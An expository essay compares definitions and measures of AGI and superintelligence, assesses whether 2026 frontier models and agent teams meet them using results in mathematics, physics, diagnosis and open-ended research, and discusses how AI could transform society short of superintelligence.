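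The measure also gives no human score that a superintelligent system would have to beat. Legg and Hutter could say only that people would do well in extremely simple environments. They thought people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is also uncomputable, and its score does not show where superintelligence begins.

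### Levels of performance and generality

Morris and colleagues' scheme is easier to use because it grades a system's *performance* by direct comparison with people. It also grades *generality*, meaning whether the system handles a clearly limited set of tasks or a wide range of them, including learning new skills. The examples below come from the paper, and the ratings of general systems date from September 2023.

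| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from the early 1970s | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | Median of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | Top 10% of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | Top 1% of skilled adults | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None; this would be artificial superintelligence |

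A general system qualifies for a level only if it performs at that level or above on most tasks. In 2023, the best language models were "competent" at short essays and simple code, but Morris and colleagues rated them "emerging" overall because the models did worse on most other tasks.

Morris and colleagues deliberately left open what share of tasks counts as "most", though they expected it to be very high and probably below 100%. The choice can determine a system's rating. For example, a system might be superhuman on 40 of 100 tasks, competent on 30 and emerging on the remaining 30. It would be a competent AGI if 70 tasks were enough, but only an emerging one, four levels below its best results, if the tester required 90.

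The top level is in some ways easier to reach than Bostrom's standard. It requires no minimum margin, so a system only slightly better than the best person at every task would count as superhuman. The system would also have to beat only individuals, not teams.

The scheme has only two categories of generality, so it is hard to classify a system that can handle software, spreadsheets and a dozen other things but not most of what people do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead proposes graded levels of generality for agents. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of criteria and benchmarks, describes these as five levels based on how many kinds of tasks an agent has mastered.

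Someone also has to build the tests. Morris and colleagues proposed no benchmark and thought a good one would continually need new tasks. Google DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), found that existing tests still didn't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lacked robust comparisons with people. It proposes a taxonomy of cognitive abilities an AGI should match.

### Beating ten thousand experts

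Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar, requiring a superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts, rather than individuals, on virtually all tasks. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. The system has to beat such groups reliably and in much less time, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

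The date keeps the standard of comparison fixed, since people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a cut-off, the experts could in theory spend part of their ten years building a superintelligence and then let it solve the problem. In 2010 they had search engines, spreadsheets and powerful chess programs, but nothing like today's language models.

A group of 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years of work over the decade, while the system would have one year at most. With 2,000 copies, each working 100 times as fast as a person, the system could put in the same amount of work in that year. Genewein and colleagues would count all the copies as one system. But matching the amount of work isn't enough, because the comparison is with the best the group could achieve, whether through an ideally sized team or its most gifted member. On a problem that depends on one rare insight,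 2,000 fast but ordinary copies might do worse than the best mathematician in the group.

No one could run this contest even once, let alone for virtually all tasks, so a tester would have to rely on indirect evidence. For example, the tester could give a system only a research field's knowledge as of 2010 and see whether it made the field's later discoveries within a year. Even that would be hard to arrange, because a modern system's training data probably includes those discoveries. Genewein and colleagues intended the bar as a rough standard clearly far above human-level AGI, not as a practical test.

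They also considered an alternative they call "human obsolescence", under which a system is superintelligent if it does virtually as well alone as it does working with a large group of people. A system could easily beat 20,000 experts and still not qualify if a few of them could improve its results by pointing out mistakes. In chess, engines outplayed the best humans well before they stopped benefiting from human help. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a person working with an engine could still beat an engine alone.

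Genewein and colleagues rejected this version because it raises the bar, possibly by a great deal if people can use AI to extend their own abilities. They also thought it encourages the mistaken view that people would be obsolete if they could add nothing to a system's reasoning. People would still be needed to use the system for things they find worthwhile.

### Counting the fields in which a system wins

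Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, offers a way to put a number on breadth. The tester sorts tasks into families, such as software or medicine, and has both the system and teams of experts attempt them. For each family, the tester calculates a standardised margin:

margin = (system's average quality − experts' average quality) / standard error of the difference

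The standard error indicates how far the measured difference might be off by chance, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The system clears a family if its margin is at least a set threshold. Chojecki suggests two standard errors. *Coverage* is the share of families the system clears.

Suppose a tester scores quality from 0 to 1 on 25 software tasks. A bot averages 0.80 and the experts average 0.74. If the gap between them has a standard deviation of 0.10 across tasks, the standard error is 0.10 divided by the square root of 25, or 0.02. The margin is 0.06 / 0.02 = 3, so the bot passes on this family of tasks.

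Now suppose the tester has ten families: software, spreadsheets, law, medicine, teaching, scientific research, negotiation, design, management and creative writing. The bot clears software and spreadsheets and fails the rest, so its coverage is 2/10, or 0.2. Chojecki requires coverage of at least 0.95 for superintelligence, so the bot would have to clear all ten families.

Another tester might reasonably decide that software is too broad to be one family and split it into websites, databases, security, testing, mobile apps and scientific computing, making 15 families in total. If the bot clears all six kinds of software, as well as spreadsheets, its coverage is 7/15, or 0.47. A third tester could keep software whole and instead split each of the eight families the bot failed into six. If the bot fails all of those too, its coverage falls to 2/50, or 0.04.

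| How the tester divides the tasks | Families | Cleared | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten broad families | 10 | 2 | 0.20 |
| Software split into six | 15 | 7 | 0.47 |
| The eight failed families split into six each | 50 | 2 | 0.04 |

The bot has not changed. Its score more than doubled because software went from a tenth of the list to two fifths. Programmers designing a benchmark could easily give software this much weight without intending to mislead, because people tend to draw finer distinctions in the fields they know best.

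*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025), a paper about the same scale, judges each family by the system's worst result on any test set in that family. This way a good average can't hide a weakness, but the rule doesn't determine how many families there should be. It would help if the tester published the list of families before seeing any results. The tester could also weight families by the hours people spend on them, though this would give little weight to rare work such as mathematical research.

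A margin of two standard errors shows that the system's lead is probably real, but not that it is large. With 2,500 software tasks instead of 25, the standard error falls to 0.002, and the bot could clear the family with an average of 0.744 against the experts' 0.74. Nobody would say that a bot with that lead "greatly exceeds" the experts, so a tester applying Bostrom's definition would also need to set a minimum size for the lead.

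Chojecki adds five further conditions for superintelligence. Among other things, the system has to produce good work cheaply, and its rate of self-improvement has to stay steady or increase in most families. These conditions make the standard stricter and change its meaning. A system that vastly outperformed people at everything, but was expensive to run or had stopped improving, would meet Bostrom's definition but not Chojecki's.

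### Is there a neutral list of tasks?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that the problem with the list of tasks has no general solution. We can't say whether a system is generally intelligent without first specifying a *task distribution*, meaning which tasks come up and how often. In the proof, any system that is better at one task than at another passes a suitably chosen threshold if only the first task comes up, and fails it if only the second does. A claim that a system is an AGI is therefore undefined, rather than false, if it doesn't mention tasks.

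Majumdar also proves that a system with any weak spot can lose its status when the mix of tasks changes. The paper calls the necessary change arbitrarily small, but the theorem applies only to changes larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. If a definition allows a system to fail 5% of its tasks, and the system currently fails none, moving 1% of the tasks to its weak spot won't disqualify it.

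These results are a good reason to state the tasks whenever someone calls a system general or superintelligent. Some lists of tasks are still better than others. A list with six kinds of software and no medicine is a poor guide to human cognitive work, even if nobody can prove that any one list is best.

The objection also weakens as systems become more uniformly capable. Majumdar shows that under the least favourable weighting of a fixed set of tasks, a system's average equals its score on its weakest task. A system that beats its comparator by the required margin even on its weakest task will therefore pass under every weighting. The bot's coverage ranged from 0.04 to 0.47 because it was excellent at two things and inadequate at eight. The weights would make no difference for a system that won in all fifty families, though someone could still add a task that wasn't on the list.

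### Is generality the wrong goal?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, object to the concept of generality itself. They argue that people are specialists who mistake their own range for generality because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player in history, plays poorly compared with a chess program that isn't particularly hard to write.

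Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that specialized systems will usually outperform general ones. An AI with limited computing power has to divide it among the tasks it learns, and training on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each of them. They therefore doubt that a system built both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would match the best specialist at either. They propose replacing the concept of AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills.

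Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already objected in December 2025 that the claim about people confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider the human brain general because it could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The disagreement is largely about whether "general" refers to what a brain could learn under ideal conditions or to what it can learn in a lifetime.

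Bostrom's definition of superintelligence doesn't depend on who is right about this, because it covers domains of interest rather than all possible problems and leaves open how the system works. A collection of specialist systems could qualify if it reliably sent each task to the right one. Goldfeder and colleagues are open to such combinations and expect them to be useful.

Their proposal also requires choosing tasks, because a tester who measures the speed of learning still has to pick skills for the system to learn. "Any task humans can do" is an extremely long list, and they don't say how to decide which other tasks are useful. But measuring learning speed could reveal a difference that measuring coverage would miss. Two agents might do equally well on every accounting task in a benchmark before a new accounting standard comes into force. One agent then reads the manual and applies the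 standard correctly that afternoon, while the other keeps making mistakes until its developer retrains it.

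## Do today's agents meet the criteria?

Before applying the criteria, a tester has to separate the product from the model inside it. A coding bot, for example, is a product that combines a language model with a scaffold, tools and instructions about what the bot may do. Those instructions can make a general model look narrow. Suppose a vendor builds a spreadsheet assistant by telling a general model to decline requests about anything else. An employee who asks it about a contract gets a refusal, and may conclude that the system is as narrow as a chess program, even though the same model could summarise the contract without that instruction.

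The models inside the best-known agents are general in this sense. GPT-6 Astra, which programmers use through Codex, also solved nearly all the problems in *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a test of research calculations in theoretical physics. Microsoft's medical system MAI-DxO got its best results with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026). If an agent only writes code, that reflects how someone has packaged or used its model and doesn't show that the model is narrow. Deep Blue, by contrast, couldn't have played checkers no matter how its instructions were changed.

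A vendor can also build a bot that really is narrow, for instance by training a small model only on spreadsheet formulas. And a product with tools and a good scaffold can do more than its model could alone. Since capability always refers to stated conditions, the locked assistant has a narrow capability even if its model has a broad one. A test of whether today's technology amounts to superintelligence should use the unrestricted model with good tools.

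### The case for yes

In *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026), an essay that Asia Times reprinted, the blogger Noah Smith argues that today's AI is already superintelligent. Computers have far exceeded people at memory and calculation for decades, but people stopped counting those abilities as intelligence because the machines couldn't do other things, such as hold a conversation or recognise complicated patterns in a text. Smith thinks language models now do such things roughly as well as people, and that combining these abilities with a computer's speed and memory produces something far beyond any human mind. He says an AI can read an entire scientific literature in a few minutes and be an expert in every subject at once.

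Smith accepts that AI is still worse than people at some tasks but argues that this doesn't rule out superintelligence, because human intelligence has gaps too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and rabbits distinguish sounds more sensitively, yet nobody concludes that people aren't truly intelligent. Smith also suspects that AI may never get much better than a thoughtful person at recommending a film, because people may already do it nearly as well as possible.

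When Smith wrote the essay, the mathematical evidence for this view was modest. AI tools had helped reclassify as solved about 100 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, mostly by finding existing solutions in the literature. The mathematician Terence Tao compared AI's contribution to that of a junior co-author who is happy to do tedious work.

The results since then are much stronger. In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Mathematicians had failed to solve it since the 1930s, as Mukunda notes in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026). The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The agents' computer-checked proof shows that they can under a smooth outside force, with speeds becoming infinite. The agents worked for up to 880,000 hours in total, or about 440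 years of full-time work for one person.

A month later, OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Each took roughly three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, far too little to run another team of 10,000 agents. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made no progress on about nine in ten. Those failures don't put it below human level, because no person had solved those problems either.

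Some of the solutions impressed specialists with their originality. The mathematician Roman Sauer had used an unusual construction in a few papers, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another field. He found the same construction in the model's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and called these solutions "deeply creative" in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026), but that concerns their impact and doesn't diminish the capability they show.

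djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year saw four. Counterexamples, which some people consider an easier kind of result, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems and a quarter of the human ones. The most famous problem to fall was the Riemann hypothesis, which Anthropic's Levent Alpöge proved on November 20 with the company's internal Claude models.

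In physics, GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer on 49 of the 50 problems in *TheoPhysEval*, at an average cost of less than $3 each. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The problems were unpublished, so the model couldn't look up the answers, and it had the tools a physicist would normally use. The graders first marked several of its answers wrong, then discovered that the model was right and the human solutions contained errors. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun et al., 2026) found the same kind of error when experts re-graded the answers to other leading physics benchmarks. After the corrections, the models scored close to the maximum.

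The medical evidence comes mainly from Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO consists of several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, debate the possible causes and settle on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the panel was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. Physicians without reference materials were right 22% of the time, according to *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On more typical emergency cases, the panel scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

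The physicians were generalists who worked alone, and Сизов points out that hospitals usually give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. A lead of 47 percentage points over generalists is large, but it might shrink or disappear against a panel of specialists. The cases were also simulated, though Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a separate study, by researchers at Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital, in which an AI model also diagnosed more accurately than doctors in a more realistic setting.

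### The jagged profile

The same models do badly at other tasks, including some that seem easier than proving theorems. Researchers call this mix of abilities, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, a *jagged profile*. It is the main reason to conclude that today's agents don't meet the criteria. Bostrom's definition requires a large lead in virtually all domains of interest, so a few dozen exceptional results can't make up for weak performance across a wide range of other work.

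Smith's comparison with animals doesn't remove this difficulty. People do worse than chimpanzees and rabbits at a handful of perceptual and memory tasks but better at nearly everything people care about, whereas today's models still do worse than competent employees at a good deal of ordinary paid work. Smith also describes language models as about as good as people at judgement and conversation, which is a problem for the claim because it would mean they have no large lead there. An AI with human-level judgement and a computer's speed might instead qualify as what Bostrom called a speed superintelligence, but only if it could do everything a human intellect can do.

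Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough" even for AGI, a much lower standard than superintelligence.

### Do the newest models still have the weaknesses?

AI models can still invent answers when they don't know a fact, although they improve so quickly that a weakness may disappear within months. Artificial Analysis measures this with its AA-Omniscience test, which looks at the questions a model doesn't answer correctly and counts how often it guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. In November 2026, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting was 59%. At that rate, if it answered 70 of 100 questions correctly, it would get about 18 of the other 30 wrong and decline to answer about 12.

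This weakness varies among the leading models. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% at maximum effort, while Gemini 4 Carbon had 11% and Gemini 4 Argon had 4%. On the same 30 questions, Argon would give about one wrong answer. So language models don't have to guess frequently. But a low rate doesn't show that a model knows a lot, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

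Poor judgement in open-ended work looks more persistent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, part of a project called CRUX, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents' judgement with a method they call *shadow evaluation*. They chose two AI papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but were not yet public. They gave an agent each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, computing power for experiments and full web access. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any conference submission. They had spent months on the same question, so they were well placed to tell real progress from a convincing imitation.

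The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help, but both papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It proposed directions similar to those the human authors had taken, then abandoned them after trying them on small or artificial datasets. It dropped its most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent and hours remaining, and both papers exceeded the conference's length limit.

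The agent also handled criticism badly. As instructed, it sent its drafts to AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. In dozens of rounds, no AI reviewer recommended acceptance. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats to its findings when it should have redesigned the study.

Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. To check whether the scaffold had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures. They haven't yet reported results for newer models. But METR's November tests included newer models, and the evaluations that the models designed were of no use to METR's staff. The latest Claude and GPT models also fell short of Epoch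 AI's standard for its employees. The newest models may have less of this weakness, but nobody has yet shown that they have overcome it.

The failures are surprising because the mathematical results from October took both persistence and originality. The most likely explanation is that the agents had very different targets. An open problem in mathematics has an exact statement, and a proof either works or doesn't. The CRUX agents had to decide for themselves what counted as a good answer, and they accepted answers that weren't good enough.

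Physical work matters less, because Bostrom's definition covers only cognitive performance. But a system may be unable to make discoveries without a person or machine to handle materials for it. Smith describes an experiment in which GPT-5 controlled an automated laboratory, chose which mixtures to test and used the results to plan the next round. The experiment cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Each round covered about 6,000 mixtures, while a human researcher might test 20 or 30 in a good month. GPT-5 still needed an existing laboratory, and many experiments take a long time however many tests run in parallel. Mukunda gives the example of cancer research, where living systems can take years to respond.

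Agents still fall short at learning on the job. Training adjusts a model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output, but these stay fixed in ordinary use. An agent given a client's unusual accounting rules on Monday can apply them on Tuesday only if something puts them back into its context window. The newest agents can keep notes and search them, which is enough for rules that fit in a page or two. Notes work less well for skills that a person builds through months of practice and couldn't write down.

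AIXI, the ideal agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, is a learning algorithm, so Genewein and colleagues think its proper counterpart is a model's architecture together with its training procedure, rather than the finished model. By that reasoning, much of the learning today happens at the company that trains the next version, with a lot of human help.

Newer models seem better at unfamiliar problems within a single session. A commenter on an essay by the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote that models scored no more than 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark that doesn't rely on language, in early 2026 and had solved it completely by September. If that is right, it weakens the argument that models can only repeat what they practised in training, but it doesn't show that they remember what they learned after the session ends.

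### Can we add up the strengths of different systems?

Lists of AI achievements are impressive partly because they combine the work of many systems. Newport points out in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that the systems that beat people at games, predict protein structures and drive cars through crowded cities have very little to do with language models. AlphaFold's ability to predict protein structures doesn't make a program that writes software any better at biology.

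The same caution applies among language models, because no single system has demonstrated all these abilities. Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models, while OpenAI's October results came from an unreleased model. GPT-6 Astra solved the physics problems, and a Gemini model had the lowest guessing rate. The coding agent in an office may run on a weaker model than any of these.

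We can fairly add strengths together if someone has actually built the combination and tested it as a whole. Much then depends on how reliably it sends each task to the right component. Suppose every specialist in a collection succeeds at 90% of the tasks in its own field and 30% of those outside it, while human experts succeed at 85%. If the program that assigns the tasks picks the right specialist 80% of the time, the collection's overall success rate is

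0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

Each specialist outperforms the experts in its own field, but the collection as a whole performs worse than they do. To match them, it would have to assign at least 92% of tasks to the right specialist. A person could assign the tasks instead, but then that person would deserve some of the credit.

MAI-DxO is a successful combination of this kind. Сизов reports that much of its accuracy comes from the strength of the underlying models, and that the panel arrangement adds more. But adding more agents doesn't help much when they all lack the same ability. In the CRUX experiments, AI reviewers found the right faults, and the agent still failed to make good use of their findings.

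### Does training on verifiable tasks carry over?

Nearly all the strongest results come from tasks with a definite answer. This is partly because such tasks are easier to test, so AI could have strengths elsewhere that nobody has measured. But it also fits with developers training models on tasks whose answers can be checked. If that training also improves judgement and taste, the gaps in models' abilities should close as they get better at code and mathematics. Otherwise, developers may have to close them one at a time.

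Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that they will. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. Programming is unusual because the internet holds an enormous record of the work itself, in the form of code. For most other jobs, it mainly holds descriptions and advice. Training a model on these is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Reed's example is the board game Dominion, which Claude writes convincing advice about but isn't very good at playing.

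Better methods might let models learn from much less data, but Reed replies that this can't help where there is no data. AI systems could also practise in simulations, but somebody has to know what success looks like before they can simulate it. In business or politics, success depends on what millions of people turn out to want, and a developer can't discover that without offering them something. Reed concludes that models will become superhuman at most work only after companies have used them for that work and collected the results.

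Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks for AI developers, as evidence that training carries over poorly from one task to another. Mechanize says an engineer spends about a week on each task, to correct a single failure observed in a leading model. If skills carried over easily, developers would have less reason to pay for these tasks.

According to Reed, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has answered similar doubts by comparing this kind of training to that of early language models. Developers trained GPT-2 only to predict text, but the text was so varied that the model picked up some abilities nobody had taught it separately. By Amodei's analogy, training on a wide enough range of scored tasks might have the same effect. Reed finds the analogy weak and thinks AI companies would have demonstrated the effect by now if it were strong.

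The Mechanize example may also be weaker evidence than it was in May. If an engineer needs a week to build a training task, that is about as long as the longest coding tasks agents can now finish, so agents might soon do much of this work. Correcting failures one at a time would then be much faster. Agents would still need a reliable way to score each new task, which is the harder part of Reed's objection.

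The results since May suggest that skills carry over well between tasks that have clear answers. One model solved problems across most of mathematics, sometimes by applying a construction from one field in another. General models were also excellent at diagnosis, but this is weaker evidence of transfer than it seems, because OpenAI may have trained its models on medical cases too. The CRUX study is evidence against transfer, because its agents were skilled engineers but lacked the judgement to recognise a weak study. A direct test would take two copies of one model, give only one of them extra training in code, and compare them on work unrelated to programming.

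Today's strongest systems can fairly be called superintelligent at solving well-defined problems in mathematics. No system has shown a comparable lead in most other domains, so none meets Bostrom's definition. The table applies the five criteria to a spreadsheet-only bot, a leading general model with good tools, and a team of thousands of agents like the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

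| Criterion | Spreadsheet-only bot | General frontier model | Team of thousands of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Fails. It works in one domain. | Partly meets it. It handles code, mathematics, physics and diagnosis, but does poorly at open-ended research and much office work. | Partly meets it. Copies of one model share its gaps. |
| Margin | Partly meets it. It writes formulas much faster than people, but has no lead in choosing assumptions. | Partly meets it. Its lead is very large in mathematics and absent where judgement matters most. | Partly meets it. Its lead grows on problems that split into parts, and much less on others. |
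| Comparator | Fails. It beats a casual spreadsheet user, but not an experienced analyst at the whole job. | Partly meets it. It beats the best mathematicians on some problems and generalist doctors at diagnosis, but loses to ordinary employees on other work. | Partly meets it. It solved a problem that had defeated a whole field, but nobody has compared it with large expert groups in most domains. |
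| Learning | Fails. Its developer has to update it for new kinds of work. | Partly meets it. It learns from instructions and notes, but its parameters stay fixed. | Partly meets it. Agents can share notes, but their parameters stay fixed too. |
| Independence | Partly meets it. It can build a sheet alone, but someone has to check the inputs. | Partly meets it. It can finish long tasks alone, but people usually choose the task and judge open-ended results. | Partly meets it. The agents can divide up the work, but people choose the problem and set up the team. |

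## Can AI transform the world without being superintelligent, or be superintelligent without transforming it?

No system today meets Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, but that doesn't limit how much today's systems could change the world. Capability and impact can each be high or low, which gives the four combinations in the table. Capability is high only if the system is superintelligent, and impact is high if the system brings lasting change to at least one important part of society.

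| | Low impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|
| Short of superintelligence | SHRDLU, which moved simulated blocks | Face recognition in a state that tracks its citizens |
| Superintelligent | A sealed system whose answers nobody uses (hypothetical) | Good's ultraintelligent machine, put to work (hypothetical) |

In the early 1970s, SHRDLU could follow typed instructions about a small world of blocks. Researchers admired it, but it changed hardly anything outside computer science.

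Face recognition is a limited skill too, but in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that widespread AI surveillance could irreversibly change policing, privacy and the power of the state. They add that whether this happens depends more on politics than on technology. The same software would have a very different impact in a country that uses it to follow dissidents than in one that uses it to unlock phones.

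The bottom row has no real examples. Most people who imagine a superintelligence picture it in use, as Good did. A sealed one is less plausible because its owners would have strong reasons to use it. But suppose a company trains such a system, tests it on problems with known answers, and then deletes it out of fear. The system would have been superintelligent during the tests, even though almost nothing outside the company changed.

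### Three grades of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone divide high impact into three grades. All three require change that is *practically irreversible*, meaning that no group could undo it even with the will, knowledge and resources. Electricity is an example, since hospitals and trade depend on it so heavily that removing it would probably cause a catastrophic loss of life. The grades differ in *breadth*, the number of areas of life that change, and *extremity*, the size of the change.

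- *Narrowly transformative AI* could irreversibly change one domain, such as warfare or education. The historical example is nuclear weapons, which changed how great powers deal with each other but left most daily work as it was.
- *Transformative AI* could irreversibly change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. One sign would be a rise in productivity across the economy.
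- *Radically transformative AI* could also change measures of human progress, such as income and health, as drastically as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did.

Only the radical grade matches Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. Two people may therefore disagree about whether AI is normal or transformative yet expect effects of the same size.

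The grades refer to potential, because nobody can be certain of a technology's effects in advance. A system sealed off from the world could therefore qualify as radically transformative while changing nothing. The grades measure impact only when people apply them to changes that have happened. For simplicity, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also chose examples in which the breadth and extremity of change rise together. This can mislead, because nuclear weapons get the lowest grade even though a nuclear war could kill more people than any event in history.

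If agents could do nearly all office work for a small fraction of its present cost, the effects would be broad, because almost every industry has accounts, contracts and schedules to prepare. They would probably reach the middle grade. That assumes agents become reliable enough for people to stop checking everything, firms well outside the technology industry adopt them, and firms reorganise so thoroughly that they can't quickly go back. A firm that still employs its accountants can cancel its AI subscription next month, but if firms close their accounts departments and colleges stop training accountants, going back would take many years.

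AI could reach the narrow grade of transformation sooner in software. It already writes nearly all the code at many companies, but those companies still employ people who know how to write it, so the change is probably reversible for now.

Reaching the radical grade would take much more. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe the industrial revolution as the start of self-sustaining economic growth that continues today. Nearly free office work would raise output, but the gain might end once firms had automated the work. Farms, building sites and hospital wards would still need people. To go further, agents would have to speed up science enough to keep growth higher, or other machines would have to take over most physical work. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone find no clear evidence that any single technology has caused a change of this size alone. They say AI may be an exception because it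 is a method that yields a cluster of technologies, including language processing, computer vision and robotics.

### Many services instead of one mind

Large effects need not come from a single very intelligent system. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes a model called *Comprehensive AI Services*, in which many separate systems each do a particular job. An AI service delivers a bounded result with bounded resources in bounded time, according to *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong. Translating a contract, for example, is a service. Drexler contrasts this with an agent that pursues open-ended goals for an unlimited time.

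Generality comes from the whole collection of services, especially those that develop new services. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments and no existing product does this. A development service would work out what the hospital needs, design a system, train and test it, deploy it, and improve it with staff feedback. The hospital would gain a new ability without any system having to be good at everything. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, Drexler explained that "comprehensive" plays the same role as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". Agents still exist in this model, as products that provide some of the services.

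Drexler expected AI services to become so comprehensive that together they would perform at a superintelligent level. If that happened, the collection could meet Bostrom's definition, and it would no longer be an example of impact without superintelligence. But the effects could be very large long before then. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think a set of services able to replace most current jobs could be radically transformative, even if it fell short of fully human-level intelligence.

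The AI industry has developed somewhat differently from what Drexler described, since companies now build many products on a few general models. These products can still be services in his sense. A spreadsheet assistant that declines all other requests is a service, even if the model inside it has broad abilities. So is a coding agent that is given one bug to fix and stops when it succeeds or reaches its spending limit. The main practical difficulty, as with any collection of specialists, is getting each task to the right one.

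### The same abilities, much cheaper

AI could also have a large impact if it never became more capable than it is now, provided it became cheap enough. Genewein and colleagues call this prospect *Cognitive Industrialization*, by analogy with machines that made goods cheap and standardised. They estimate that the computing power a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times a year, and that better algorithms cut the computation needed to run a model of given ability to about a third each year. Multiplied together, these would make a fixed piece of AI work about 4.5 times cheaper every year. They assume a factor of 4, so that work which costs $1 billion today would cost, after n years,

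cost = $1,000,000,000 / 4^n

This gives about $244,000 after six years, $15,000 after eight and $950 after ten. At that point almost anyone in a rich country could afford, at least occasionally, an AI run that only the largest companies can pay for today. Developers' prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen even faster since 2023, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year in the estimates that Genewein and colleagues cite, though part of that fall comes from competition between sellers.

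The ten-year extrapolation is the weak point. The $1 billion run would still cost about $1 million after a decade if costs only halved each year, or if they fell fourfold a year for five years and then stopped falling. A university or a medium-sized firm could pay that for something important, but most individuals couldn't. Genewein and colleagues think some degree of Cognitive Industrialization is highly plausible even if their figures are wrong by several orders of magnitude.

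They also give reasons why cheaper computation might not make useful work equally cheap. The most valuable tasks may require newer and larger models that cost more to run. Companies may use much of their computing power for AI research instead of serving customers. In cybersecurity, cheaper AI helps both attackers and defenders, so each side may use far more of it.

Lower prices don't make the agent's work more accurate either, so someone may still have to check it. Suppose the bakery forecast costs $10 and an analyst charges $100 to check it. If the forecast became free, the bank would save only $10 of the $110. Such price cuts matter most where checking is also cheap, as it is for a computer-checked proof or code with good tests.

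### Automation that uses less intelligence

People often automate mental work without building anything that thinks. Grace (2020), in *Automated intelligence is not AI*, gives the example of toast. Someone once had to hold bread near a fire, watch it and judge when it was done. A toaster holds the bread at the right distance from a predictable source of heat for the right time, so no judgement is needed. Cleaning an oven by hand requires recognising different kinds of dirt and planning how to remove them, whereas a self-cleaning oven just gets very hot. A chocolate-maker with a rabbit-shaped mould no longer needs to know what a rabbit looks like.

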